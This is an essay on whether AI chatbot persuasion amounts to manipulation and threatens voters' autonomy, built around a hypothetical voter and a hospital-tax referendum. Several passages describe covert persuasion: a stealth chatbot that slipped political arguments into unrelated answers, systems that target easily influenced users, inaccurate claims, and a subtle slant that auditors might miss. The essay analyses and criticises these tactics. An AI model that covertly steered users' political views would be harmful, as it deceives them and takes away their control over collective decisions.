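Several chatbot companies are better than one, but companies can compete for customers and still want the same laws. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income partly because it is closely associated with AI developers, who might promote it as a response to job losses, whereas they have no obvious stake in abortion. If every company in the city wanted the hospital tax to fail, perhaps because it would also fall on their data centres, Ana could keep switching chatbots and still get the same advice. Hayek's answer works only if competing companies push voters in different directions.

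### New values or a changed opinion

Some warnings about AI persuasion bring to mind something closer to brainwashing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation, as distinct from ordinary manipulation. Philosophers mostly discuss it in debates about free will, using thought experiments in which a supernatural being or a brain engineer reprograms all or most of a person's mental states. Ana might go to bed caring about hospitals and wake up with very different values. Most people feel that she would no longer be acting freely. Some philosophers argue that if earlier causes determine everything we do, we are all in a similar position, so free will is incompatible with determinism.

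Ordinary manipulation is much more familiar and includes guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and appeals to what one's friends will think. These tactics leave most of a person's values unchanged and often depend on them. A guilt trip about hospital patients, for example, would hardly work on someone who did not care about them.

On present evidence, the effects of AI persuasion are closer to those of ordinary manipulation than to those of global manipulation, whether or not a particular conversation is manipulative. A chatbot that shifts someone's support for a policy by several points leaves nearly all of their other beliefs and desires unchanged. The closest example of global manipulation in the research is the recommender that Carroll and colleagues simulated, with users represented by lists of numbers. Nobody has measured how ten years with a single AI companion would affect a real person's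 values.

For Ana, the difference is enormous. Someone who has changed her mind about one tax can change it back, using the values she already had. But very small changes in many people can decide an election, so a persuader doesn't need to reprogram anybody to win one.

### Deciding an election without controlling a voter

Suppose a referendum has a million voters, and 49 percent of them support the side that the chatbot's owners prefer. That side has 490,000 votes, 10,000 short of half. The chatbot then talks to every voter, wins over 30,000 opponents and loses no supporters. The owners' side now has 520,000 votes, or 52 percent, although 97 percent of voters have not changed sides.

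By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, the system may have controlled nobody, because 480,000 of the 510,000 opponents it targeted resisted its influence.

The owners may have had a very good idea in advance of how many opponents would change sides, though they could not have known which ones. Suppose each opponent independently has a 5.9 percent chance of switching. The expected number of switchers is about 30,000, with a standard deviation of about 170, so the actual number will almost always be within about 500 of 30,000. The owners therefore have nearly complete control over the result, even though on Shepherd's measure they have very little control over how any given opponent votes, since they succeed with about six in a hundred.

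Real voters are less independent of one another. If a scandal breaks or an argument backfires, thousands of people react in the same way and the errors no longer cancel out. The owners may also misjudge how persuasive their system is. For example, Velez and colleagues estimated a one-point gain from stealth persuasion, but the 95 percent confidence interval ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so an owner who needed one more point could not have relied on it.

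Reach and opposition matter as much as persuasiveness. In a two-way vote with fixed turnout, the owners win if

own reach × own effect − rival's reach × rival's effect > 50 − starting support.

Reach is the share of voters a system talks to, and effect is the number of percentage points it gains among them. The right-hand side is the gap to a majority, which is 1 point in this example. If both systems have an effect of 3 points, the results are:

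| Owners' reach | Rival's reach | Net gain, in points | Final support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 3.0 | 52.0% |
| 10% | None | 0.3 | 49.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 49.0% |
| 100% | 50% | 1.5 | 50.5% |

With a tenth of the reach, the owners still change 3,000 votes but lose. An equal rival cancels their effect. Without a rival, they need to reach just over a third of the voters to win. If they reach everyone, a rival has to reach about two-thirds of the voters to stop them.

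The formula is a simplification. It treats each side's effect as fixed, but an argument may work less well on someone who has already heard a rebuttal. It also leaves out the possibility that the people a system reaches are the hardest to persuade.

How much control a 3-point effect gives also depends on how close votes usually are. Suppose initial support for a measure is equally likely to be anywhere between 45 and 55 percent. Owners without a rival can get the result they want if support starts between 47 and 53 percent, which happens in 60 percent of cases. If initial support is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 70 percent, they can do so in only 15 percent of cases. The same system therefore gives its owners much more control in an evenly divided city. This adds to the concern raised by Kunievsky's model, in which a ruling elite prefers to keep opinion close to an even split.

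### What keeps influence from becoming control

The reply that influence is not control is therefore sound under certain conditions. One is that voters hear from rivals. This is demanding because, under the formula, a rival has to push in the opposite direction, reach a similar number of people before the vote, and persuade them about as well. Hackenburg and colleagues described many decisions about laws, investments and institutions as contests won by whichever side is more persuasive. If one side has the best AI system and the other has canvassers, the canvassers will cancel only part of its effect. Private conversations make it even harder for opponents to respond, as Altman feared.

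An AI system's limited reach can protect a vote even if no rival counters its influence. The owners of a system that talks to a tenth of voters would need an effect of more than 10 points among those voters to overcome a one-point gap. But a popular assistant can gain reach by being useful, without anyone noticing a political change.

People also need to be able to leave. Switching can be fairly easy. When Velez and colleagues recruited people who already used a chatbot, they asked them to have it write a document about their preferences that the new assistant could use. A company that pushes its views openly may give people a reason to leave. When the researchers replayed users' messages to an assistant instructed to persuade openly, a program that predicts which replies people prefer scored the new replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the stealthy ones. But customers who have no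 reason to suspect anything will not leave, even if switching is easy.

Much therefore depends on whether somebody notices. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which was obvious to users. A subtler slant is harder for any one user to notice, because users can't see what the chatbot tells other people. Velez and colleagues thought independent auditors could detect it by asking a chatbot the same questions over time and checking whether its answers become more political. That should work for an instruction that applies to everybody, but it may not work for a system that singles out easily influenced users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained.

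Finally, noticing helps only if people can still undo the effect. Voters who learn that the clause about roads never existed can demand another vote, and many will have drifted back to their old opinion by then. But some effects outlast their cause. On X, people kept following the accounts that the ranked feed had led them to. Some decisions are also harder to reverse than opinions. The city can vote again on the hospital tax next year, but by then a hospital may have closed for lack of money.

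## Is a preference still your own after an AI system has changed it?

Ana's mother taught her that a city should look after its sick, and Ana reads a newspaper that often reports on hospital waiting lists. Suppose that months of conversation with the chatbot then make her care less about hospitals. The chatbot's owners could say that they are only the latest of many influences on her. They could argue that everyone's preferences come from parents, schools, friends and the media, so Ana never had an unshaped preference to protect.

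This objection works against anyone who thinks people must be the original source of their own wants. But the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that nobody would be autonomous by that standard. It holds that autonomy need only require the capacity to assess one's desires and values critically. Psychological disorder, social conditioning and outside manipulation can all interfere with that capacity.

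Still, if the mother's lessons left Ana's preference her own and the chatbot's conversations did not, the lessons and the conversations must differ in some way. Philosophers have proposed several tests for this difference. The hardest case for these tests is one without lies. Suppose that everything the chatbot told Ana was true, but that it steered the conversation towards waste and bureaucracy whenever hospitals came up.

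### Does she approve of what she wants?

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that a desire is a person's own if the person, on reflection, wants to have it. In Frankfurt's best-known example, a drug addict craves the next dose but wishes the craving would go away. The craving is a first-order desire, and the wish to be rid of it is a second-order desire, a desire about a desire. Because the two conflict, the craving the addict acts on is in an important sense not their own.

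By this test, Ana should ask whether she is glad to care less about hospitals. The new preference is alien to her if the change embarrasses her, and her own if she thinks she used to be sentimental and now sees more clearly. Its origin doesn't matter, so the test avoids the objection that all preferences have outside sources.

Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation* recounts how philosophers have argued over this test in the case of advertising. Robert Arrington used it to defend advertisers, writing that he fully accepted most of the desires that advertisements gave him and often bought the same product again without regret. Roger Crisp replied that most people also want not to be manipulated without their knowledge, so a desire produced that way always conflicts with at least one second-order desire. Richard Lippke went further, arguing that advertising promotes a whole way of life built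 around buying things, so people who have absorbed it naturally approve of wanting the products.

Lippke's point applies to Ana too. Months of talk about waste may have changed both how much she cares about hospitals and what she thinks of people who care about them. Her approval may then show only how thoroughly the chatbot influenced her. Asking whether she approves of her approval doesn't help, because the chatbot could have shaped that as well, and the same doubt would apply to any further level of approval.

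### How did she come to want it?

In 1991, John Christman proposed judging whether a desire is autonomous by how it developed. On his account, it is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. The lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

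Aylsworth illustrated this with the story of a New Jersey cinema that supposedly sold more popcorn and soda by flashing advertisements too briefly for the audience to notice. The story was a hoax, but filmgoers who learned that a hidden message had caused their craving would presumably disown that craving, even if they like popcorn.

To apply the test to Ana, someone could show her a full record of her conversations and the owners' instructions to the chatbot. She might well say that she would have stopped using it if she had known. She already knows how her mother influenced her and doesn't mind. So Christman's test can distinguish the mother's influence from the chatbot's, which Frankfurt's may not. It also suggests that a company could publish its instructions.

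But the chatbot has already changed Ana by the time she reads the record. She may now find her old concern childish and be grateful to be rid of it. Christman's conditions on reflection are supposed to deal with this. Aylsworth suggested, for example, that a brainwashed cult member might not be rational enough to meet them. Ana, however, still reasons about as well as she ever did. To say that the chatbot has inhibited her reflection, one would need some other way of telling good reflection from bad.

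Feminist philosophers have raised a similar problem about ordinary upbringing. A woman raised to eat very little so that her husband and sons can eat well may look back on her childhood and find nothing to resist. Some of these philosophers conclude that a test of autonomy must also take into account what the person wants, or how unjust the circumstances were. But somebody has to decide which wants are acceptable, and it would be risky to let a government or a chatbot company decide that for voters.

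Alfred Mele also considers how people came to have their values, comparing two characters, Chuck and Sally. Chuck spent years hardening himself until he enjoyed killing. Sally was kind until manipulators gave her similar values overnight. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* calls one explanation of the difference a "bypassing" view, on which Sally's new attitudes bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, while Chuck used his. A rival view focuses on the manipulators.

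Ana read the chatbot's replies, thought about them and sometimes disagreed, so the conversations probably did not bypass her reasoning. On a bypassing view, her new preference could therefore be her own. A manipulator-focused view would give more weight to the owners' steering of her.

### Would the preference change if the reasons did?

According to another family of theories, whether a preference is your own depends on whether you respond to reasons. If Ana would reconsider on learning that the hospital's waiting list has doubled and two wards have closed, her own judgment still controls her preference. If nothing could change her mind, her preference looks more like a habit that somebody has trained into her.

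John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential theory of this kind to explain moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, they thought that people must be responsive and also take responsibility for how they make decisions. Taking responsibility includes seeing themselves as agents and accepting that others may fairly blame or praise them. Ana does both, since she would defend her vote to her neighbours and would be annoyed if they blamed the chatbot for it.

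This test barely addresses who supplies the reasons. The chatbot has left Ana's judgment intact and repeatedly shown her true stories about waste, and she responds sensibly to each one. Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, fits this case well. He holds that manipulated people can still respond to reasons, and that manipulators exploit this capacity for their own ends.

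People who change their minds because of a chatbot's facts, as many seem to have done in the experiments, would mostly pass this test, even if somebody had chosen the facts unfairly. The test can also be too strict, since some attachments that are plainly a person's own hardly respond to reasons. Parents, for example, don't love their children less when they learn that other children are better behaved.

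### When the system shapes the reflection too

All these tests rely at some point on Ana's ability to think about what she wants, and past influences have shaped that ability too. Andrew Sneddon had this worry about advertising. He distinguished autonomous choices from "deep autonomy", which involves the capacity to reassess one's whole idea of a good life. Deep autonomy requires openness to other ways of living and a language rich enough to describe them, and he thought advertising damaged both.

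Anne Cunningham objected that this standard grants autonomy only to the few people who reflect on the deep questions of life, and that it would count almost any ideology, including Catholicism, as a threat to autonomy. Aylsworth thought this was partly unfair to Sneddon, since autonomy comes in degrees and people can have a capacity without constantly using it. A Catholic may also have adopted the faith autonomously.

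*Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation* reports that Sarah Buss and Peter Railton both took the endless series of approvals as a reason to stop explaining autonomy through deliberation or endorsement. The paper instead defends a theory based on deliberation, which it claims handles both this regress and manipulation better than competing theories do.

A test that relies only on Ana's present judgment can't rule out that someone has shaped that judgment. This applies to her mother as much as to the chatbot. But her mother wasn't her only influence. Ana also went to school, argued with friends and read things her mother disliked, and if she still cared about hospitals afterwards, her concern had passed some independent checks. She could check her new preference in similar ways, by not using the chatbot for a few months or by talking it over with people who don't use it. If she still has the preference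 afterwards, that doesn't prove it is hers, but it is better evidence than a feeling of approval.

Most of the effects in the persuasion experiments faded within months, so the chatbots had probably not taken over the participants' ability to reflect, although some participants may simply have forgotten what they heard. This finding offers little reassurance about people who consult one system for years and even ask it whether they should trust it.

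### Manipulation that leaves autonomy intact

In 2005, Buss challenged the view, held by many philosophers, that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. She argued that manipulators usually don't take away a person's ability to choose. They rely on it and try to influence the choice. She also denied that an autonomous person would rationally refuse to be manipulated. Manipulation and deception are, in her words, "often quite benign and even valuable", and her main example was courtship, which may even require some of both.

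The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. The first is that people who act on false information, as Ana would if she believed in the invented clause, may keep their values and their ability to reason but lose the ability to achieve what they chose, and so lose autonomy in one sense. The second is that the kinds of manipulation an autonomous person would accept, such as those in courtship, may not be wrong.

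Even if Buss is right, she answers only part of the argument from fabricated preferences. Ana may have less of a personal complaint, but the owners could still decide the referendum.

Aylsworth used Christman's test to defend some manipulation, comparing two invented social media users. Maya's sites use a psychological profile to exploit her unconscious fears, and she buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo tells his favourite site that he wants to read a wider range of political views, but he keeps going back to a few partisan outlets. The site has inferred that he unconsciously wants to be attractive, so it shows him advertisements suggesting that well-read people have more sex appeal. Ricardo starts to read more widely and believes he does so simply because he enjoys it.

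On Crisp's account, both sites violated their users' autonomy. Aylsworth disagreed about Ricardo. The site helped Ricardo do what he had said he wanted, so he might accept what it did if he found out. Aylsworth compared him to Samantha, who asks a hypnotist to help her stop smoking and doesn't care how. If the hypnotist succeeds by playing on an unconscious fear, Samantha arguably ends up more autonomous than before.

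Aylsworth acknowledged that this view still condemns most persuasive advertising, because few people would accept being manipulated for someone else's profit. He also admitted that Ricardo might be disgusted to learn about the method, in which case his new reading habits would not be autonomous. Others think something is wrong with manipulation even when the person benefits. Suppose someone has decided to leave an abusive partner, and a friend manipulates her to stop her from going back. That may be justified overall, but it would have been better to find another way. Renzo argues that this is because the friend, however kind, is imposing an end on her instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue her own.

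Aylsworth noted that a manipulator might create both a desire and the person's approval of it, but he did not try to solve this problem in depth. A political chatbot raises another difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* compares an individual's claim to run part of her own life with a group's claim to govern itself. The individual's claim is that any power over that part of her life is illegitimate unless she authorises it. Ricardo can authorise a website to change what he reads. But if Ana authorises the chatbot to change how she votes, the result of the vote also binds Tomas, who never authorised the chatbot.

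### Are rights the better explanation?

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) argued that manipulation is wrong only when it influences someone's reasoning by means other than giving them more reasons, and in doing so infringes some other right they have against interference. She abandoned explanations of the wrong based on lost autonomy or damaged reasoning.

Gibert's evidence is a set of cases in which influence worsens someone's reasoning but seems harmless. A saleswoman shows a customer the expensive suits first, so that the ties look cheap. A lawyer picks a charismatic expert witness to win over the jury, and a basketball player taunts an opponent into taking bad shots. Gibert's intuition was that none of these people wrongs anybody. A negotiator does act wrongly, however, by bringing up sensitive information about a counterpart to shame him into a bad deal.

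Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replied that many of these cases are more controversial than Gibert allowed. For instance, American judges can exclude evidence that is likely to mislead a jury, and rugby players can be penalised for faking an injury. Even if the tactics are permissible, special conventions may explain why. Boxers are allowed to knock each other out in the ring, but this doesn't show that knocking people out is normally fine. Parmer also objected that Gibert had no general theory of which rights against interference people have. When a critic offered a case of wrongful manipulation that seemed to infringe no such right, Gibert suggested a right not to be misled, which Parmer considered ad hoc.

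An advantage of Gibert's view is that we can decide whether someone has wronged Ana without first settling whether a preference is really hers. If she has a right not to be misled, the invented clause infringes it. Using her father's death might infringe her privacy. The months of true but one-sided conversation are harder to count as a wrong, since they don't clearly infringe any familiar right. One would have to argue that people who rely on an assistant have a right to know whose aims it serves.

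Parmer's point about conventions could also help the chatbot's owners, since election campaigns are contests in which voters expect some tricks. But while Ana expects them from a canvasser wearing a campaign badge, she has no reason to expect them from an assistant she uses for recipes and tax forms.

### Asking users how they want to change

Some AI researchers have tried to turn ideas like these into designs. In an early proposal, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) thought that methods such as penalising departures from "safe shifts" overlooked the changes people welcome from a recommender. To tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones, a system would have to learn its users' meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences).

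This is close to Frankfurt's idea. People can enjoy a film while wishing they didn't, or dislike mushrooms while wishing they liked them. They also care about how their tastes change, and may welcome a new taste that comes from experience but resent one that somebody planted.

Ashton and Franklin suggested that a recommender could warn users before showing them something likely to change them, much as film ratings warn about content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them correct any mistakes. If Ana clicks on every angry post about the council but wishes she didn't, she could tell the system, and it could stop treating her clicks as conclusive evidence of what she wants.

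The proposal was short and included no experiment. A warning would require the system to predict how a post would change a particular person, which is very difficult. Ashton and Franklin also recognised that a recommender might change users' meta-preferences and then be presented as following them. They thought meta-preferences were more stable than ordinary preferences, but did not know how easily a system could shift them.

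### Limits on how far a system may move someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want. They argue that preferences have several layers, from passing urges to lasting values, change over time, and form partly through interaction. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend or value, often treats preferences as a fixed target instead. Kanwal and Tran propose letting a system promote a person's well-being only within five constraints, to keep it from satisfying preferences by overwriting them.

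Designers can limit a system's influence by capping how far the preferences they expect a person to have after using it differ from those they would expect under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. One cap applies to the difference at each point in time, and another applies to the sum of the differences over time.

Suppose Ana's concern for hospitals would stay at 80 on a 100-point scale without the chatbot, but falls by one point a month for six months with it. The monthly gaps between the two scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 21. A limit of 20 on the total would rule this out, and so would a limit of 5 on the gap in any month.

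Such limits would restrain a system that tried to remake someone's values, but small permitted changes to many residents' preferences could still decide a close vote. The limits could also block good arguments, since someone who learns of a serious danger ought to change their priorities quickly.

Another constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not regret how things went, judged by the preferences they have at the end. This mathematical constraint has the same weakness as Frankfurt's test, because a system could meet it by changing the preferences the person uses to judge. The limit on influence makes that harder, which is a good reason to use the two constraints together.

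A constraint on "epistemic integrity" forbids the system from making people's factual beliefs that affect what they want less accurate on average. That would rule out the invented clause but might allow a one-sided selection of true stories. Inner coherence means avoiding conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. If Ana wants low taxes and cares about hospitals, the chatbot could reduce the conflict by making her care less about hospitals. Kanwal and Tran would rather revise a practical goal to fit a deeper commitment, but their formula measures only the amount of conflict. The last constraint requires the system to preserve people's options when it is unsure what they want.

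*Constructive Alignment* sketches a research programme, and nobody has shown that a system can follow these rules. A system can't observe Ana's preferences directly, and someone must choose the baseline, the limits and the way to measure each quantity. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices involve values. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide if a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

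### Comparing chatbots with citizens who deliberate

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares how chatbots change people's views with how a deliberative poll changes them. In a deliberative poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again.

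Hewitt and colleagues used the results of four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023, on 65 proposals about subjects such as taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots. They then recruited 4,088 Americans and paired each with one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They assigned three-quarters of the participants to discuss one of the policy topics and the rest to chat about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

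About 44 percent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction and include some of the ordinary variation in how people answer the same question twice.

Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This pattern was statistically significant for both sets of questions and did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects on people's views, though participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

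But the chatbots did not bring people closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but barely changed after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations, although the rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suspected that the chatbots agreed with users more than a fellow citizen from the other side would, but they did not test this.

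The benchmark is based on the judgment that deliberative polling is a legitimate way to change people's minds, so influence in the same direction is better, other things being equal, than influence in a different one. Hewitt and colleagues defend this by arguing that people can agree on a fair process without agreeing on which policies it should favour. They acknowledge that experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, that the ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and that their data are all American. They also left out immigration because polls go out of date. A chatbot might give people better information than a poll does, and would score worse as a result.

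Hewitt and colleagues call the benchmark procedural, but it measures the outcome. They accept that two processes can move average opinion the same way for different reasons, and they advise against training models to score well. A company could also match the polls on nearly every proposal and slant its chatbot on the one that affects its profits. The overall pattern would hardly change, so they recommend examining large differences one by one, especially those that benefit the company. For the hospital tax, that would require a deliberative poll on the tax itself. If residents who used the chatbot turned against the tax while residents who deliberated did not, the city would have good reason to investigate the owners, though it still wouldn't know whether Ana's change of mind was her own.

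## Is persuasion by an AI system deception, manipulation or ordinary argument?

In experiments, chatbots have persuaded people largely by giving them many factual claims, which looks like rational persuasion. If the chatbot in Ana's city turned her against the hospital tax by telling her about the hospital's budget, she may have no more to complain about than a reader of a good newspaper article. Good arguments may therefore be the exception to premise 2. But Ana can inspect a reason properly only if she can find out whether it is true, and persuasive chatbots get many facts wrong.

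### How accurate are the claims?

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that chatbots had made while trying to persuade people. A language model with web search scored each claim for accuracy from 0 to 100, and on a sample its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The average score was 77, and 81 percent of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

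Accuracy fell under the most persuasive instruction, which was to supply facts and evidence. Under that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 percent of them were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. When told to supply facts and evidence, it therefore made nine or more inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two, but also about twice as many accurate ones.

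Newer models were not always more accurate. In one of the experiments, more than 30 percent of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. One model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims were also not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies are not more compelling than the truth. He thinks someone who needs a million facts runs out of good ones.

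Rand and Pennycook's team told the chatbots in their election experiments to stick to the facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that most of the claims the team checked were accurate, but that across countries and models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. If both sides in an election used such chatbots, they could mislead voters more in one direction than the other without anyone intending it. In a commentary quoted by Science News, the political scientist Lisa Argyle called such slanted and persuasive falsehoods "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance".

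### Do people weigh the claims or count them?

False claims would do less damage if people could spot them. In the comparison with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

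Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the analysis, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues offered several possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In either case Ana would be responding to reasons, even if some of them were false. But people might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Twenty poor arguments could then move her more than three good ones, which would be hard to call rational persuasion.

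The data can't separate these explanations, though there is a little evidence against the idea that people were too overwhelmed to think. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, but months later the AI systems' effect had shrunk by no greater a proportion than the human persuaders' effect.

### What manipulation is

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and some doubt that it has a single definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts into those that define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

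The definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason fits subliminal advertising, as in the New Jersey cinema story, but it is very narrow. Someone who exaggerates the benefits of a plan, or makes a friend feel guilty for opposing it, has not bypassed anyone's reason, yet most people would call both tactics manipulative.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed an influential version of the trickery account in 1996. On his view, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet. The canvasser who keeps bringing up the death of Ana's father is tricking her if he thinks her anger is irrelevant to whether the tax is a good idea.

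Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, objects that this leaves out cases such as a husband who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. The husband isn't trying to give her a mistaken belief. The pressure account covers him because it defines manipulation as attaching a penalty to refusal that is too small to count as coercion. On its own, it doesn't cover a liar who attaches no penalty.

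Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defined manipulation as "hidden influence". A manipulator deliberately exploits a weakness in how a person makes decisions, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Deception is one form of it. In their example, someone gets a partner to clean the house by lying that a mother is about to visit. The partner decides rationally, but based on a false belief. Nagging and guilt trips are difficult to fit into this definition because they are obvious. Susser and colleagues suspected that people who use them are usually trying, and failing, to hide what they are doing.

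### Three chatbots against the hospital tax

Suppose the hospital in Ana's city has run 100 projects, and eight of them wasted money. A chatbot tells Ana about those eight and never mentions the other 92. Everything it says is true, but Ana may conclude that the hospital wastes most of its funding.

The selective chatbot doesn't pressure Ana, and it doesn't bypass her reason, since she thinks about what she reads. Whether it tricks her depends on what its owners believe. If they know that the eight projects are exceptions, they are trying to give her a belief they consider unjustified. If they sincerely think the hospital is badly run, they are advocates making a case. For Susser and colleagues, it would also matter whether Ana knows that someone is making a case. A lawyer in court also leaves out evidence that helps the other side, but the jury expects this and hears from another lawyer.

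A careless chatbot has instructions to supply as many facts as possible, and nobody checks them. It is the closest of the three to the chatbots in the survey experiments, and most of the standard accounts have trouble with it. Its owners would be just as happy with true claims as with false ones, so they aren't trying to trick anyone or, strictly speaking, to deceive. If the chatbot argues openly, its influence isn't hidden. There is also little sign of pressure. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but on average they stayed for seven. The chatbot bypasses reason only if people count its arguments instead of weighing them. It can still leave Ana with nine false beliefs in nine minutes.

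A covert chatbot presents itself as a general assistant and adds arguments against the tax when residents ask about something else. The psychologist Jacob Teeny gave Science News a milder example: someone asks about dinner, and the chatbot mentions that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. The closest real case is the stealth chatbot that Velez and colleagues built to argue about universal basic income. When a reply ended with a paragraph about basic income that seemed forced, their software could delete that paragraph before the user saw it. The chatbot's arguments for the policy often left out the drawbacks, while its arguments against it often began by acknowledging the benefits.

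This is plainly an attempt at hidden influence, even if every sentence was true. But Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation strictly succeeds only when the target doesn't notice it, and some users grew suspicious. It also changed very few minds. The single open conversation in the same experiment worked far better, and participants had little doubt about its aim. They rated that chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" than a chatbot that discussed autumn. So far, the clearest case of manipulation has been much less persuasive than chatbots that were fairly open about what they were doing.

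### Can a system without intentions manipulate or deceive?

Most philosophers think that only a being with intentions can manipulate. To explain why, Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, use an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which someone apologises for having manipulated a friend without meaning to or realising it. The apology sounds odd. Deception, as usually defined, also requires an intention to cause a false belief. If AI systems have no intentions, they can neither manipulate nor deceive. They would be tools that make human manipulators more effective.

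That answer works well for the covert chatbot, because somebody wrote its hidden instructions, but less well when a system learns a tactic that nobody chose. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of an engineer at Instagram who trains an algorithm to find videos that interest people. The algorithm ends up showing them propaganda for an insurrection together with advertisements for guns, because some viewers are thrilled, others are horrified, and both groups keep watching. The viewers seem to have been manipulated, but the engineer did not foresee this.

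A definition of manipulation that drops intentions and includes anything that influences people by bypassing their reasoning is too broad. For example, a man three months sober might see a stranger who resembles his former partner, with whom he used to drink, and suddenly want to get drunk, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. The account that uses the Instagram example therefore adds a condition that the influence must help explain why the behaviour producing it occurs. The stranger's face doesn't look the way it does because of its effect on the man, whereas the algorithm shows the propaganda partly because of its effect on viewers.

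Training by reward can easily meet that condition. For example, one chatbot in the 2025 persuasion experiments sent whichever draft a second model rated most persuasive, so each reply was chosen for its expected effect on the participant. This doesn't settle whether the reply also bypassed the participant's reasoning, which is often unclear when the reply is full of facts.

Klenk avoids this difficulty by defining manipulation as negligent influence. On his account, manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons. They needn't want their target to believe anything false. For example, a politician who gives sound arguments for protecting the environment purely because they win votes would still be manipulating voters.

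This account handles the careless chatbot better than the others do. The system that picked among drafts did not reward replies for being true or relevant, and using it with the freely downloadable models lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. But the account also applies to many ordinary politicians. Any campaign that tests several honest slogans and prints the most effective one looks negligent in Klenk's sense. His definition may identify a real fault, but a fault this common can't by itself show that AI systems threaten democracy in a new way.

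It is also unclear whether a language model can be negligent. If it can't intend anything, it presumably can't neglect anything either. The people who build and instruct it can be negligent, so Klenk's idea seems most useful for asking what they rewarded the system for and whether they checked what it told people. Cardiff University reaches a similar conclusion, calling the algorithm the manipulator but making companies responsible for taking precautions before they release it. A campaign that in late 2026 tells a chatbot to pack its replies with facts has less excuse than an engineer in 2015, who might have been honestly surprised by what an algorithm learned, because published experiments now show that this instruction can lower accuracy considerably.

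### Why false beliefs matter when wants stay the same

Suppose that 60 of every 100 voters care enough about hospitals to accept the tax, and that the money would go to hospitals. A chatbot convinces 12 of the 60 that the council will spend it on roads. Only 48 then vote for the tax, and it fails, even though no voter's preferences have changed and the 12 still want what it would have paid for.

These 12 chose sensibly, given what they believed, as did the partner who cleaned the house. But like the autocrat with the misleading adviser, they could still decide and had lost control over what their decision achieved. A theory of self-government must therefore cover more than whether people's wants are their own.

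Now suppose the chatbot doesn't change the 12 voters' beliefs but gets them to care less about hospitals. The result is again 48 to 52, but this time a fact-check wouldn't win back any votes, because a want can't be false. For the same reason, an auditor would have no correct answer to compare their new priorities with.

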